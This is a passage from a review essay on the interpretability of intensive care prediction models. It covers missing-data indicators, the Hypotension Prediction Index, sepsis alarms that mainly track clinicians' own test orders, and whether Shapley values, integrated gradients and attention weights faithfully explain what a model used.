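Some of the missingness features are hard to interpret even on their own, such as the standard deviation of the 0/1 indicators. If heart rate is missing from 10% of the hours, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and it is also 0.3 if heart rate is missing from 90% of them. A positive weight on this feature therefore means that the diagnosis is more likely in children whose heart rate the staff recorded about half the time, a pattern few doctors have considered.

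The whole model has a weight for each feature and each diagnosis, or 1,040 × 128 = 133,120 weights, more than half as many as the LSTM with indicators, which has about 227,000. Someone interested in a single diagnosis needs only 1,040 of them, while any prediction from the LSTM uses nearly the whole network.

### When a missing reading counts as 120 beats

The team needed so many features because a plain linear model can do very little with a missingness indicator. For one variable in one hour, its contribution to the total is

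w × x + θ × m

Here x is the measurement and w is its weight. The indicator m is 1 if the measurement is missing and 0 otherwise, and θ is the weight on being missing. Suppose that x is heart rate in beats a minute, w is 0.02 and θ is 2.4. If the reading is missing, the programmer sets x to 0 and m to 1, so the contribution is 2.4. A measured heart rate of 120 would contribute the same amount, since 0.02 × 120 = 2.4. The model therefore treats a missing reading as a heart rate of 120 for every patient.

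One child's heart rate may be missing because she has gone for a walk, and another's because the staff are busy resuscitating him. The linear model adds 2.4 to both children's scores. Filling the gap with the last known reading helps only a little, because the model then adds 0.02 times that reading plus an amount for the gap that is still the same for both children. An LSTM can combine the gap with everything that came before it, so it can learn to treat the two cases differently.

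The linear rule is clear enough for anyone to see that it is medically absurd. The LSTM's rule may be much more sensible, but nobody can read it. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel ask whether a linear model keeps its main advantage, interpretability, when it relies on hard-to-understand features for its accuracy. A linear model with 1,040 overlapping features has lost most of that advantage, though it could still give a doctor the exact contribution of each feature to a prediction, which the LSTM cannot.

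This arithmetic may also help explain why logistic regression performed poorly outside Boston. In Uddin's data, 99% of the Boston patients had a coma score on record, compared with 65% at the other hospitals. The linear model learned a fixed adjustment for a missing score from the 1% of Boston patients without one, then applied it to the 35% of patients elsewhere who lacked a score. Uddin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

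Lipton, Kale and Wetzel defend the LSTM partly by arguing that its inputs remain intelligible, but their own results weaken this defence. An LSTM given only a record of which measurements were missing, without their values, reached a micro AUC of 0.841. Its AUC averaged over the diagnoses was 0.783, slightly better than that of the logistic regression with all 1,040 features. For children on dialysis with end-stage kidney disease, the pattern of missing values alone gave an AUC of 0.904, and adding the measurements lowered it to 0.880.

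Leaving out the indicators does not remove this information. Without them, the LSTM did better when the team filled gaps with zeros than with realistic values (0.866 against 0.860), which suggests that it had learned to recognise a zero as a gap. So even an input labelled simply "glucose" can also indicate whether anyone thought the test worth doing.

Rudin's side could offer better models than the study's linear one, such as a sparse score or an additive model with curves, but the team tried neither. They also did not ask any doctors to read the weights or the network. They showed that accuracy can make a linear model hard to understand, but not that every accurate simple model has this problem.

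### A logistic regression that doctors find opaque

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hypotension Prediction Index as a logistic regression. Abgrall and colleagues cited this blood pressure warning as hard to explain.

It is hard to understand because of its inputs. A catheter in an artery records the pressure wave of each heartbeat, and software measures features of the wave's shape. The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that the developers, Hatib and colleagues, picked the 23 most predictive features from more than 2.6 million possible combinations. The index runs from 0 to 100, and a value of 85 is the usual signal to consider treatment. A doctor could add up 23 weighted numbers with a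 calculator in a few minutes, but if one of them were, say, the squared steepness of the upstroke divided by the area under the wave, the doctor would not know whether it ought to be high or low.

Critics suspect that the index mostly reflects the current blood pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* says that the developers used the outcome to select their training data. Suppose that every example of a stable patient came from a moment when the mean pressure was above 75 mmHg, while the examples of patients about to deteriorate included many readings between 65 and 75. A model could then learn that any pressure below 75 means trouble, and it would perform very well on test data chosen in the same way. At the bedside, however, many patients stay at 72 for an hour without harm. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the index and the pressure at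 the same moment had a rank correlation of 0.99, so sorting the moments by either one gave almost the same order. The same review cites a pooled AUC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead, but validation studies with a similar selection problem would inflate such a figure.

Rellum and colleagues compared the index with a simple alarm that sounds when mean blood pressure falls below a fixed threshold. Their 91 surgical patients had 448 episodes of low pressure. Index alerts lasting 40 seconds gave 2.6 minutes' warning on average, and low pressure followed 56% of them. An alarm set at 72 mmHg gave about the same warning and missed equally few episodes, but low pressure followed only 27% of its alerts. The index therefore appears clearly better, with about 0.8 false alarms for every true one, against 2.7 for the pressure alarm.

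However, the index had to stay high for 40 seconds before its alarm went off, while the pressure alarm went off at once. When the team removed the delay, the index was right only 31% of the time. When they gave both alarms a 40-second delay, the differences largely disappeared. So most of the index's advantage seems to have come from the delay, which can be added to any monitor.

Randomised trials have not resolved the dispute. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports on 99 surgical patients. Those whose treatment was guided by the index had shallower and briefer episodes of low blood pressure, but more episodes of high pressure. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a pilot trial of 214 patients in which the index made no difference, possibly because the anaesthetists often did not act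 on the alerts. Both trials compared the index with standard care, not with a pressure alarm set at 72 with a delay, so they do not show whether the 23 features add anything.

People found this problem by plotting the index against the blood pressure. Reading the formula would not have exposed it, even though the formula is linear. Plotting works just as well for a deep network.

### Can doctors read the curves?

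Additive models and points scores avoid most of these difficulties, because each measurement has one curve or one row of points. Zhu and colleagues say that users at any level of medical expertise can interpret their scorecards. They offer no experiment with clinicians to support this, but they do describe a useful discovery about the coma score, which runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3 (deepest coma). Without constraints, the program gave patients with a score of 3 a lower risk than patients with a score of 6. The team saw that this made no medical sense and forced the risk to rise as the coma deepened. With this rule and similar ones for three other variables, the AUC of the 10-variable score at the other hospitals rose slightly, from 0.840 to 0.844.

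This resembles the pneumonia case on a smaller scale, and it supports Rudin's view that readable models let people find mistakes. But the people reading the model were its developers, who knew what to look for and had plenty of time, unlike a doctor on a night shift.

The curves themselves can also be hard to read. Additive models that use small decision trees tend to produce jagged curves, and a reader has to decide which jumps are real. Smoother curves are easier to read but may hide a real threshold. Doctors disagree about which they prefer, and some want the jumps kept for measurements with a narrow range, such as temperature. A curve is also hard to interpret if its horizontal axis shows the standard deviation of the coma score over twelve hours, because a patient waking from an anaesthetic and a patient sliding into a coma can have the same value.

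Additive models can also be too large to read quickly. When Zhu and colleagues gave an additive model built from small trees all 49 of their variables, it needed about a thousand splits, as many as the boosted trees. A reader can still study the additive model one curve at a time, which is impossible with the boosted trees, but this takes far longer than reading a scorecard with 48 entries.

### Deep networks that doctors might read

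Rahman and colleagues tried to get the accuracy of a recurrent network in a form that people can take apart. Their network has one memory cell for each measurement, and the cells cannot influence each other. The heart rate cell responds only to heart rates. When a new reading arrives, the cell takes a new value h. It then drifts back towards a baseline μ until the next reading:

current value = μ + (h − μ) × e^(−γ)

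The number γ grows with the age of the reading, at a rate the network learns for each variable. Finally, the network multiplies each cell by a weight and adds the results to get the log odds.

Suppose a fast pulse sets the heart rate cell to 0.8, the baseline is 0.2 and γ has reached 0.5 a few hours later. The cell's value is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.57. With a weight of 1.5, heart rate adds 0.85 to the log odds. The 0.57 reflects the patient's last pulse reading, decayed toward the baseline, whereas nobody could say what the same value in an ordinary LSTM cell referred to. A doctor who thinks the network has the direction of an effect wrong can change the sign of the weight.

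This network predicted treatments for an unstable circulation with an AUC of 0.862, matching the best unrestricted networks and exceeding boosted trees at 0.848. Rahman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. This result is the best evidence for Rudin's view in a task where deep networks have an edge, though the unrestricted networks might have scored higher if the team had allowed them to be larger.

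The network cannot combine two measurements by itself, so the team also gave it the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. This became one of the most influential inputs, but the network would miss any important combination that nobody had thought to add.

The curves are also less exact than those of an ordinary additive model. The heart rate cell's output depends on earlier heart rates too, so a pulse of 120 can add different amounts for two patients, and the published curve is a smoothed average over many patients and hours. Although the network has no missingness indicators, the influence of a reading fades over time, so a patient whose nurse checks the pulse every ten minutes can get a different predicted risk from an identical patient checked every two hours.

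### A fair comparison

No study has yet compared a sparse score, an additive model, boosted trees and a large deep network on the same intensive care patients, using the same hours of data, and then asked doctors to read the models. Such a study would need to prepare each model's inputs equally carefully, since poor preparation has lowered AUC more than the wrong choice of model. It would have to test predictions of events in the next few hours as well as deaths, and include patients from hospitals whose data were not used in training. It should also report how many false alarms each model raises for every patient it correctly flags, because a difference of 0.01 in AUC may mean several extra alarms a shift or none.

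Ease of understanding should be tested separately from accuracy. Researchers could plant errors in each model, such as reversing the effect of lactate or making a missing coma score lower the predicted risk. They could then give intensive care doctors two minutes with each model's display and count how many errors the doctors find. Doctors could also try to predict how the risk would change if the patient's blood pressure fell by 10 mmHg. If they did no better with an additive model than with a deep network and an explanation, the additive model's readability would help little at the bedside, even if it helped developers. If they found most of the errors planted in the additive model, a hospital could weigh that against the loss in AUC, which for predictions of death appears to be one or two hundredths where the models were developed and may be much larger at other hospitals.

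## Do models learn the patient's illness or the staff's behaviour?

A prediction model can be accurate because it tracks how ill a patient is or how worried the staff are. In the Los Angeles records, an LSTM could predict diagnoses fairly well just from which measurements were missing. Critics of black boxes fear that a doctor cannot tell which kind of information a model relies on, and may mistake a prediction based on her own worry for independent evidence.

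### From suspicion to order to prediction

The invented four-year-old from the first section had a lactate of 1.8 in her first hour and 4.6 in her fourth, with no results in between. Someone had to order the second test. Perhaps a nurse saw that the girl had become pale and drowsy, which none of the recorded columns captures, and told the doctor, who suspected sepsis. When the order entered the record, the missingness indicator for lactate switched from 1 to 0. A network trained on thousands of earlier children may have learned that an unplanned lactate often comes before shock, so it raises her predicted risk and the doctor gets a warning about a child she is already treating. This might happen even if the result were normal.

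Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate information about clinicians' decisions, such as an unscheduled test order, from information about the patient's physiology, such as the test's result. A test that everyone gets at six in the morning reflects no particular suspicion. They point out that the two kinds of information can conflict. If a doctor orders a test because she fears a dangerous illness and the result is normal, she may rule the illness out, while a model that relies on the order still predicts a high risk.

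A model that has learned only the staff's behaviour can still do well in an ordinary test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that staff order a lactate test for 90 of them and for 90 of the other 900. The model scores every patient with an order 1 and everyone else 0. If we pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the chance that only the septic patient has an order is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of a tie is 0.18, and ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Half of the alarms are correct, a higher proportion than for either version of the Epic sepsis model. But in the hours before each patient's first order, every score is 0, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model gives no warning until a doctor has already acted.

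Such an alarm can also mislead doctors because it looks like strong evidence, going off for 90% of septic patients and 10% of the others. Consider a doctor who orders the lactate because she puts the chance of sepsis at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If she treats the alarm as new information, she will multiply the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, and conclude that the chance is 69%. The chance is still 20%, because the alarm was only a response to her own order.

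### What the time of a test reveals

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival, compared with the results. Using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, they predicted three-year survival from each of 272 kinds of test separately. For each kind, one additive model used the result and another used the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind. Both models also used age, sex and race. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

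The white blood cell count often rises in infections, but survival also varied with the timing of the test. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at that time. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. The difference was larger when the time since the last test was considered. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their last test, and 97.4% among those with an abnormally low count after at least a year without a test.

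These figures probably exaggerate the effect in intensive care. The study included people visiting clinics, so the hour of a test partly distinguished outpatients from inpatients, though some of the pattern remained after adjusting for this. In an ICU everyone is seriously ill, and night-time tests are common. The test result was also a better predictor than its timing for several tests that matter in intensive care, including lactate, arterial oxygen and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

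Still, intensive care data can mislead in the same way. Researchers once attributed a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' blood glucose to the body clock. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes later work that traced the pattern at least partly to staff testing sicker patients more often.

### Predicting death from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues asked how well a deep network could predict outcomes from orders alone. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals and gave a recurrent network the charges from the first day, along with basic facts about the patient and the admission. A bill lists the tests and drugs but not the results. Many doctors could still guess the diagnosis from the sample bill of one heart attack patient, which includes two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin to prevent clots and a room with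 heart monitoring.

The network predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published deep network that used full records, including results, vital signs and notes. The AUCs were 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be relying mostly on signs of what clinicians already suspect, and that a model should beat the AUCs achieved with orders alone before anyone uses it for individual decisions.

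That is a sensible minimum, but the gap for death is larger than it looks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network with an AUC of 0.89 ranks them wrongly 11% of the time. At 0.95 the figure is 5%, so the full records seem to remove more than half of the errors. The comparison is rough, because the two networks used different patients and the bills stopped at midnight, which left only half an hour of data for someone who arrived at 11:30 pm. Charges also reflect the patient's condition as well as the staff's suspicions. If a bill includes a drug that raises blood pressure, the patient's pressure was probably low. Even if orders alone predict well, a network that also has the measurements may not depend on the orders.

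### Sepsis warnings before the first order

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which tested the first Epic sepsis model on 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 with all predictions up to discharge included, but fell to 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

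But in 85% of the septic cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate before the patient met the criteria. Using only predictions made before the first such order, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At the hospital's alarm setting, about 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, roughly the same share as among all patients. Kamran and colleagues suspect that including antibiotics in the model's inputs was part of the problem.

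Part of the Epic model's 0.15 drop in AUC occurred because early predictions are based on less data. The team therefore built a second model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Orders cannot explain this 0.09 drop, so perhaps only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's drop reflects its use of them.

The scoring method may also have distorted the figures. Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score, as an alarm system would. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) shows that this tends to give higher scores to patients whom the model scores for longer. Suppose the scores are random numbers, and each septic patient has one while every other patient has two. When a septic patient is compared with a non-septic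 one, the septic patient's score will be the highest of the three only a third of the time, so the AUC will be 0.33 instead of 0.5.

At Michigan, half of the septic patients met the sepsis criteria within five hours, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. This difference could have lowered the AUCs of 0.62 and 0.47. It could also have raised the AUC of 0.87, because that test ran until discharge and septic patients typically stayed about three times as long as the others. When Do and colleagues matched the lengths in their own data, the AUC rose by 0.04 in one dataset and 0.08 in the other. A similar correction would raise the 0.47 to between about 0.51 and 0.55, which is still very poor.

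Epic's second model, which uses boosted trees that each hospital tunes on its own records, does much better. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC fell only slightly when they excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the septic patients it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. However, doctors saw the alarms during the study, so an alarm could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that made a patient count as septic, though the rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals introduced the new model.

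Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this difficulty by running the same model silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUC did not fall when they removed predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed those made after the first lactate order. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. The AUC may have fallen because the lactate analysis involved sicker patients, who are harder to rank.

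| Model and study | AUC before sepsis | AUC before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| First Epic model, Kamran and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Model without orders, Kamran and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second Epic model, Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Second Epic model, Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | No fall before cultures or antibiotics; 0.75 before lactate |

Models therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on staff having already acted. But most of these patients were not in intensive care, and the second model is weaker there. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in ICUs.

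### An intensive care network in Berlin

Do and colleagues tested a deep network on intensive care patients only. They trained it on American records and then applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in Berlin. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within six hours fell from 0.84 to 0.67. When the alarm was set to catch 80% of cases, patients without sepsis set it off 0.55 times an hour in Berlin and 0.25 times an hour in the American data.

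The network had a missingness indicator for every input, and Do and colleagues warn that these indicators can encode the testing habits of one hospital. This is a plausible cause of the fall, but there are others. The Berlin records had no data on cultures, so the team inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and sepsis was nearly twice as common there. Retraining the network without the indicators and testing it again in Berlin would show how much they contributed.

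### Staff decisions in the definition of sepsis

Removing orders from a model's inputs would still leave it predicting an outcome that depends on them. Wong and colleagues, for example, counted a patient as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the doctors missed a case and never treated it, a correct warning would count as a false alarm. A model trained on such labels learns partly to predict what doctors will do.

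The labels may also come too late. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis onset under a standard definition. At one balanced alarm setting, the model that Dutta and colleagues tested typically gave 3.4 hours' warning of onset. A clinician like those surveyed would have wanted to start treatment more than three hours before that warning. However, clinicians may be more alert when reading a written case than when working on a busy ward, and Wong and colleagues found that warnings often came before clinicians' actual orders.

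Predicting death avoids the labelling problem, because recording a death doesn't depend on a clinician's suspicion. But treatment still affects who dies, which is how the asthma pattern arose.

### A hidden hazard or ordinary chart reading?

Caruana and others who want readable models worry that using a model can change the behaviour it depends on. Suppose the hospital with 100 septic patients installs the lactate model, and its nurses begin to wait for the alarm before raising concerns. Staff now order a lactate for 60 of the 100 instead of 90. Only an order can set off the alarm, so it now misses 40 patients instead of 10. The model's earlier test results would not show this. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a different change, in which a doctor sees an unexplained high risk and orders more tests to find the reason. Those orders could then raise the predicted risk further. Both fears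 are reasonable, but none of these studies observed such a loop in a working hospital.

In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel accept the danger and cite the pneumonia case, but argue that models will inevitably learn something from treatment. Their LSTM seems to have recognised gaps filled with zeros. Filling them with the last heart rate would leave exact repeats, which a network could also learn to spot. Treatment also affects the measurements themselves. A mean pressure of 65 indicates something different in a patient on a large dose of noradrenaline, and the drug's effect on the pressure remains in the data even if the drug column is deleted.

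Lipton, Kale and Wetzel add that doctors also learn from the staff's behaviour. A doctor reading a chart notices which colleagues have seen the patient and infers their thinking from their orders. Lipton and his colleagues therefore think that removing this information completely may be undesirable as well as difficult. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and intuition, which the record may not contain in any other form.

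The argument is convincing about what programmers can remove, but less convincing about safety. A doctor reading a chart knows which orders are her own, so she will not count her own suspicion twice. She can ask a colleague why he ordered a test, and she will probably hear about it when the hospital makes that test routine. A risk score combines all of this into one number. The doctor who placed the order learns nothing from that number, but a senior doctor responsible for thirty patients may find it a useful summary of what the bedside staff fear. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on orders for planning staff and beds.

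Some dependence on staff behaviour is inevitable, but the amount can vary between models. Hospitals can measure it, as the different results for the two Epic models show.

### How researchers found the problem

The researchers in these studies all found the problem without examining the inside of a deep network. Kamran and colleagues changed which hours counted in the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a new network on orders alone, much as Lipton, Kale and Wetzel had done with missing values, and Agniel and colleagues compared two sets of simple models. This supports the view that good testing can achieve much of what people expect from interpretability.

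Readability would probably have helped less here than it did with pneumonia. Unlike the asthma rule, a positive weight on antibiotics looks sensible, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, which people usually call interpretable, and a doctor could have read every weight without seeing that its warnings came too late. Its replacement is harder to read but performed much better, although local tuning may explain part of the improvement.

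But the standard test had not found the problem either. An AUC of 0.87 looked excellent, and it took people who understood how hospital records are made to suspect that some of the predictions were worthless. A list of the model's inputs was a useful clue, and a company can publish that list even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. The Berlin result shows another limit of testing, because it revealed a large loss of accuracy but not the cause.

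### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train three versions each of a deep network, boosted trees and an additive model on the same intensive care patients. One version would use only what the bedside monitors record automatically, another only the orders and their times, and the third all the data. They would then compare the models in the hours before the first order, using records of the same length for patients with and without sepsis. A panel of doctors could read the full charts afterwards to decide who had sepsis and when it began, so that the diagnoses would not depend on who had received antibiotics.

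The same models should also run, without showing staff their predictions, in a unit that is about to change its habits, such as by testing every patient's lactate every six hours. If the full network still clearly outperformed the version based on orders, both before the first order and after the change, its predictions would reflect more than staff suspicion. If its accuracy fell sharply after the change while the monitor-only version's held steady, Caruana's fear would be justified for that network. To find out whether alarms change staff behaviour, a hospital would have to show the predictions in some randomly chosen units, hide them in others, and compare how soon staff ordered tests for patients who turned out to have sepsis.

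## Do explanation methods show what the model used?

A doctor who suspects that a sepsis alarm only reflects her own worry might check the alarm's explanation. If it attributes most of the risk to lactate, she may conclude that the network responded to the blood result. Whether she is right depends on the explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what the model used. Rudin, Babic and Ghassemi doubt that post-hoc explanations are faithful, and Lipton wants evidence for each method. Researchers have since gathered some of that evidence from hospital records, and their results depend heavily on the explanation method and how they test it.

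### Dividing a risk between two signs

The most popular kind of feature attribution in medicine uses Shapley values, which game theorists introduced in the 1950s to share a reward among players who had earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the reward is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

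Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that excludes input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such group. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when input i is added.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 15% with high lactate alone, 10% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both signs, the prediction can be built up from 5% by adding the signs in either order. If lactate comes first, it adds 10 percentage points and blood pressure then adds 25. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 5 and lactate then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, lactate adds 20 points and blood pressure adds 15, which together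 make up the 35 points between 5% and 40%.

A second model treats the signs quite differently but gets the same attributions:

| | Neither sign | High lactate only | Low pressure only | Both | Lactate's share | Pressure's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Second model | 5% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 15 points |

The effects of the two signs add up in the second model, but in the first, the signs together raise the predicted risk far more than the sum of their separate effects. The display doesn't show the doctor this difference. If she corrected the patient's blood pressure, the predicted risk would fall by 25 points in the first model and by 15 in the second. Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, warn that the displayed values do not show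 how the prediction would change if a measurement were different, though many doctors would probably read them that way.

Listing all four risks would solve the problem for two signs, but ten signs have 1,024 combinations. Some methods also attribute a share to each pair of inputs, which would reveal the extra 20 points in the first model. But ten signs have 45 pairs, which is still a lot to read at a bedside.

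### What it means to remove a measurement

The formula requires a prediction for a patient whose lactate is unknown, but a network needs a value for every input. A programmer should in principle average the predictions over all the values lactate might have taken. Programmers often insert one typical value instead, and the attribution then depends on which value they chose.

Ho and colleagues made this choice less arbitrary. They studied an LSTM that predicts death in the intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, using 398 inputs from 9,855 stays. After the first hour, they gave the network the change in each measurement since the previous hour instead of its value. Removing an input then means treating the measurement as unchanged for that hour. The invented four-year-old from the first section had heart rates of 120, 131, 144, 158 and 166. Removing the rise in the fourth hour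 gives 120, 131, 144, 144 and 152, which a real child could easily have.

An exact calculation is infeasible because each added input doubles the number of groups. The usual shortcut, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a random sample of altered versions of the patient's record and fits a weighted linear formula to the predictions. By the rule of thumb that Ho and colleagues describe, a day of hourly data on 398 inputs requires about 21,000 altered records for one patient.

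Explanation methods can also attribute risk to filled-in values. *ISeeU* (2019), an early use of Shapley values in intensive care, applied them to a deep network that predicted death from two days of measurements in 22,413 patients. Bilirubin was missing from 98% of the hours, so the programmers copied it from other hours or used the average. When the method attributes part of the risk to bilirubin in a given hour, the value was therefore almost always not measured in that hour.

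These attributions can still help developers. Ho and colleagues give the example of a drug that doctors use only when they withdraw life support. A network could learn to predict death from that drug, and its predictions would be accurate but useless. A large attribution to the drug would reveal the problem.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this rate along a straight path from a baseline patient to the real one:

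IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) ] dα

Here x is the patient's data, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. A computer approximates the integral in steps, often about 50. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline's.

To apply this to the first model above, let L and P run from 0 for a normal lactate or pressure to 1 for this patient's value, and suppose that

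risk = 5 + 10L + 5P + 20LP

This formula reproduces the four risks. The gradient for lactate is 10 + 20P, and P averages one half along the path, so lactate's share is 20 points. Pressure's share is 15. These shares equal the Shapley values and would be the same for the second model, so this method does not show the interaction either.

If the last term is 20L²P instead, the four risks and the Shapley values stay the same, but integrated gradients now attributes 23.3 points to lactate and 11.7 to pressure. The Shapley calculation uses only the four risks, while integrated gradients also depends on how the risk rises between them. A doctor who compared the two displays would see different values for lactate, and no further study of the model could show that either was wrong, because both were calculated correctly.

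### Attention weights

Some networks seem to come with an explanation built in. An attention layer gives each hour of a patient's stay, or each word of a note, a score s, and turns the scores into weights:

aₜ = e^(sₜ) / Σ e^(s)

summary = Σ aₜ × hₜ

Here hₜ is the network's output for hour t, and the final prediction depends on the summary. The weights add up to 1, so a designer can shade each hour by its weight and present the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

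The shading can mislead. Suppose three hours have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and their outputs would separately give log odds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The weighted total is 1.04, a risk of 74%. Swapping the first and last weights moves the darkest shading from the last hour to the first, but only lowers the total to 0.96, a risk of 72%. Such similar outputs are likely in a recurrent network, because each hour's output already carries information from earlier hours.

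Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weight of each word in a text with its gradient and with the change in output after deleting the word. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. On these summaries, the average rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.47, which means that attention and the other measure put roughly seven in ten pairs of words in the same order, compared with five in ten by chance. For a simpler network without memory, the correlation with the gradient was 0.68 to 0.81.

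*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) also tested the effect of altering the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, and very different weights could usually be found that gave the same prediction. For one negative film review, the heaviest weight could be moved from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) ran similar tests on medical notes and also found only a modest correlation between attention weights and gradients.

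Jain and Wallace conclude that nobody should treat standard attention weights as explanations. Part of their evidence relies on gradients, and they acknowledge that gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance, which weakens that part. The fact that other weights would have worked also doesn't prove that the network made no use of the ones it had. But a doctor who sees an hour shaded for its high attention weight will assume that the prediction would have been different without that hour, and the weights alone give her no good reason to think so.

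### Testing explanations by deletion

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a deep network's prediction to compare against, so they test explanations indirectly. Removing the inputs that a method ranks as important should change the prediction a lot, and removing the others should change it only a little. The first change is called comprehensiveness and the second is called sufficiency.

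Suppose a network predicts a 40% risk. It predicts 12% without the inputs that a method ranked highest, and 35% without the ones ranked lowest. Comprehensiveness is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, and sufficiency is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. One way to combine them is 0.28 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.27.

However, removing an input means replacing it with another value. If a patient has a blood pressure of 200 over 125, replacing the systolic pressure with 119, the average among the patients in *ISeeU*, puts it below the diastolic pressure, which is impossible. The network has never been trained on such a patient, so its prediction may be arbitrary. If the predicted risk changes sharply, the cause may be that the systolic pressure was important or that the new record was impossible. Ho and colleagues point out that methods that scale inputs down instead of removing them produce similar absurdities, such as half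 a chest X-ray.

Researchers can avoid this by deleting the highest-ranked inputs from all the records, training a new network on what remains, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The gaps should matter much less because the new network has learned from records with the same gaps, but it may use different inputs from the original. If the original relied entirely on lactate and ignored blood pH, which tends to fall as lactate rises, a faithful explanation would rank lactate first. After lactate was deleted, the new network could learn to use pH and lose hardly any accuracy, so the faithful explanation would get a poor score. Retraining therefore measures how much the inputs reveal about the outcome, which may differ from what the original network used.

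### Six methods against random highlighting

The broadest recent comparison is by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, the same network with an attention layer added, and a transformer.

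In each pairing, they explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen cases and scored the explanations with the combined deletion formula above. As a control, they also scored explanations that highlighted inputs at random. Any method that identifies what a network used should easily score better than this control.

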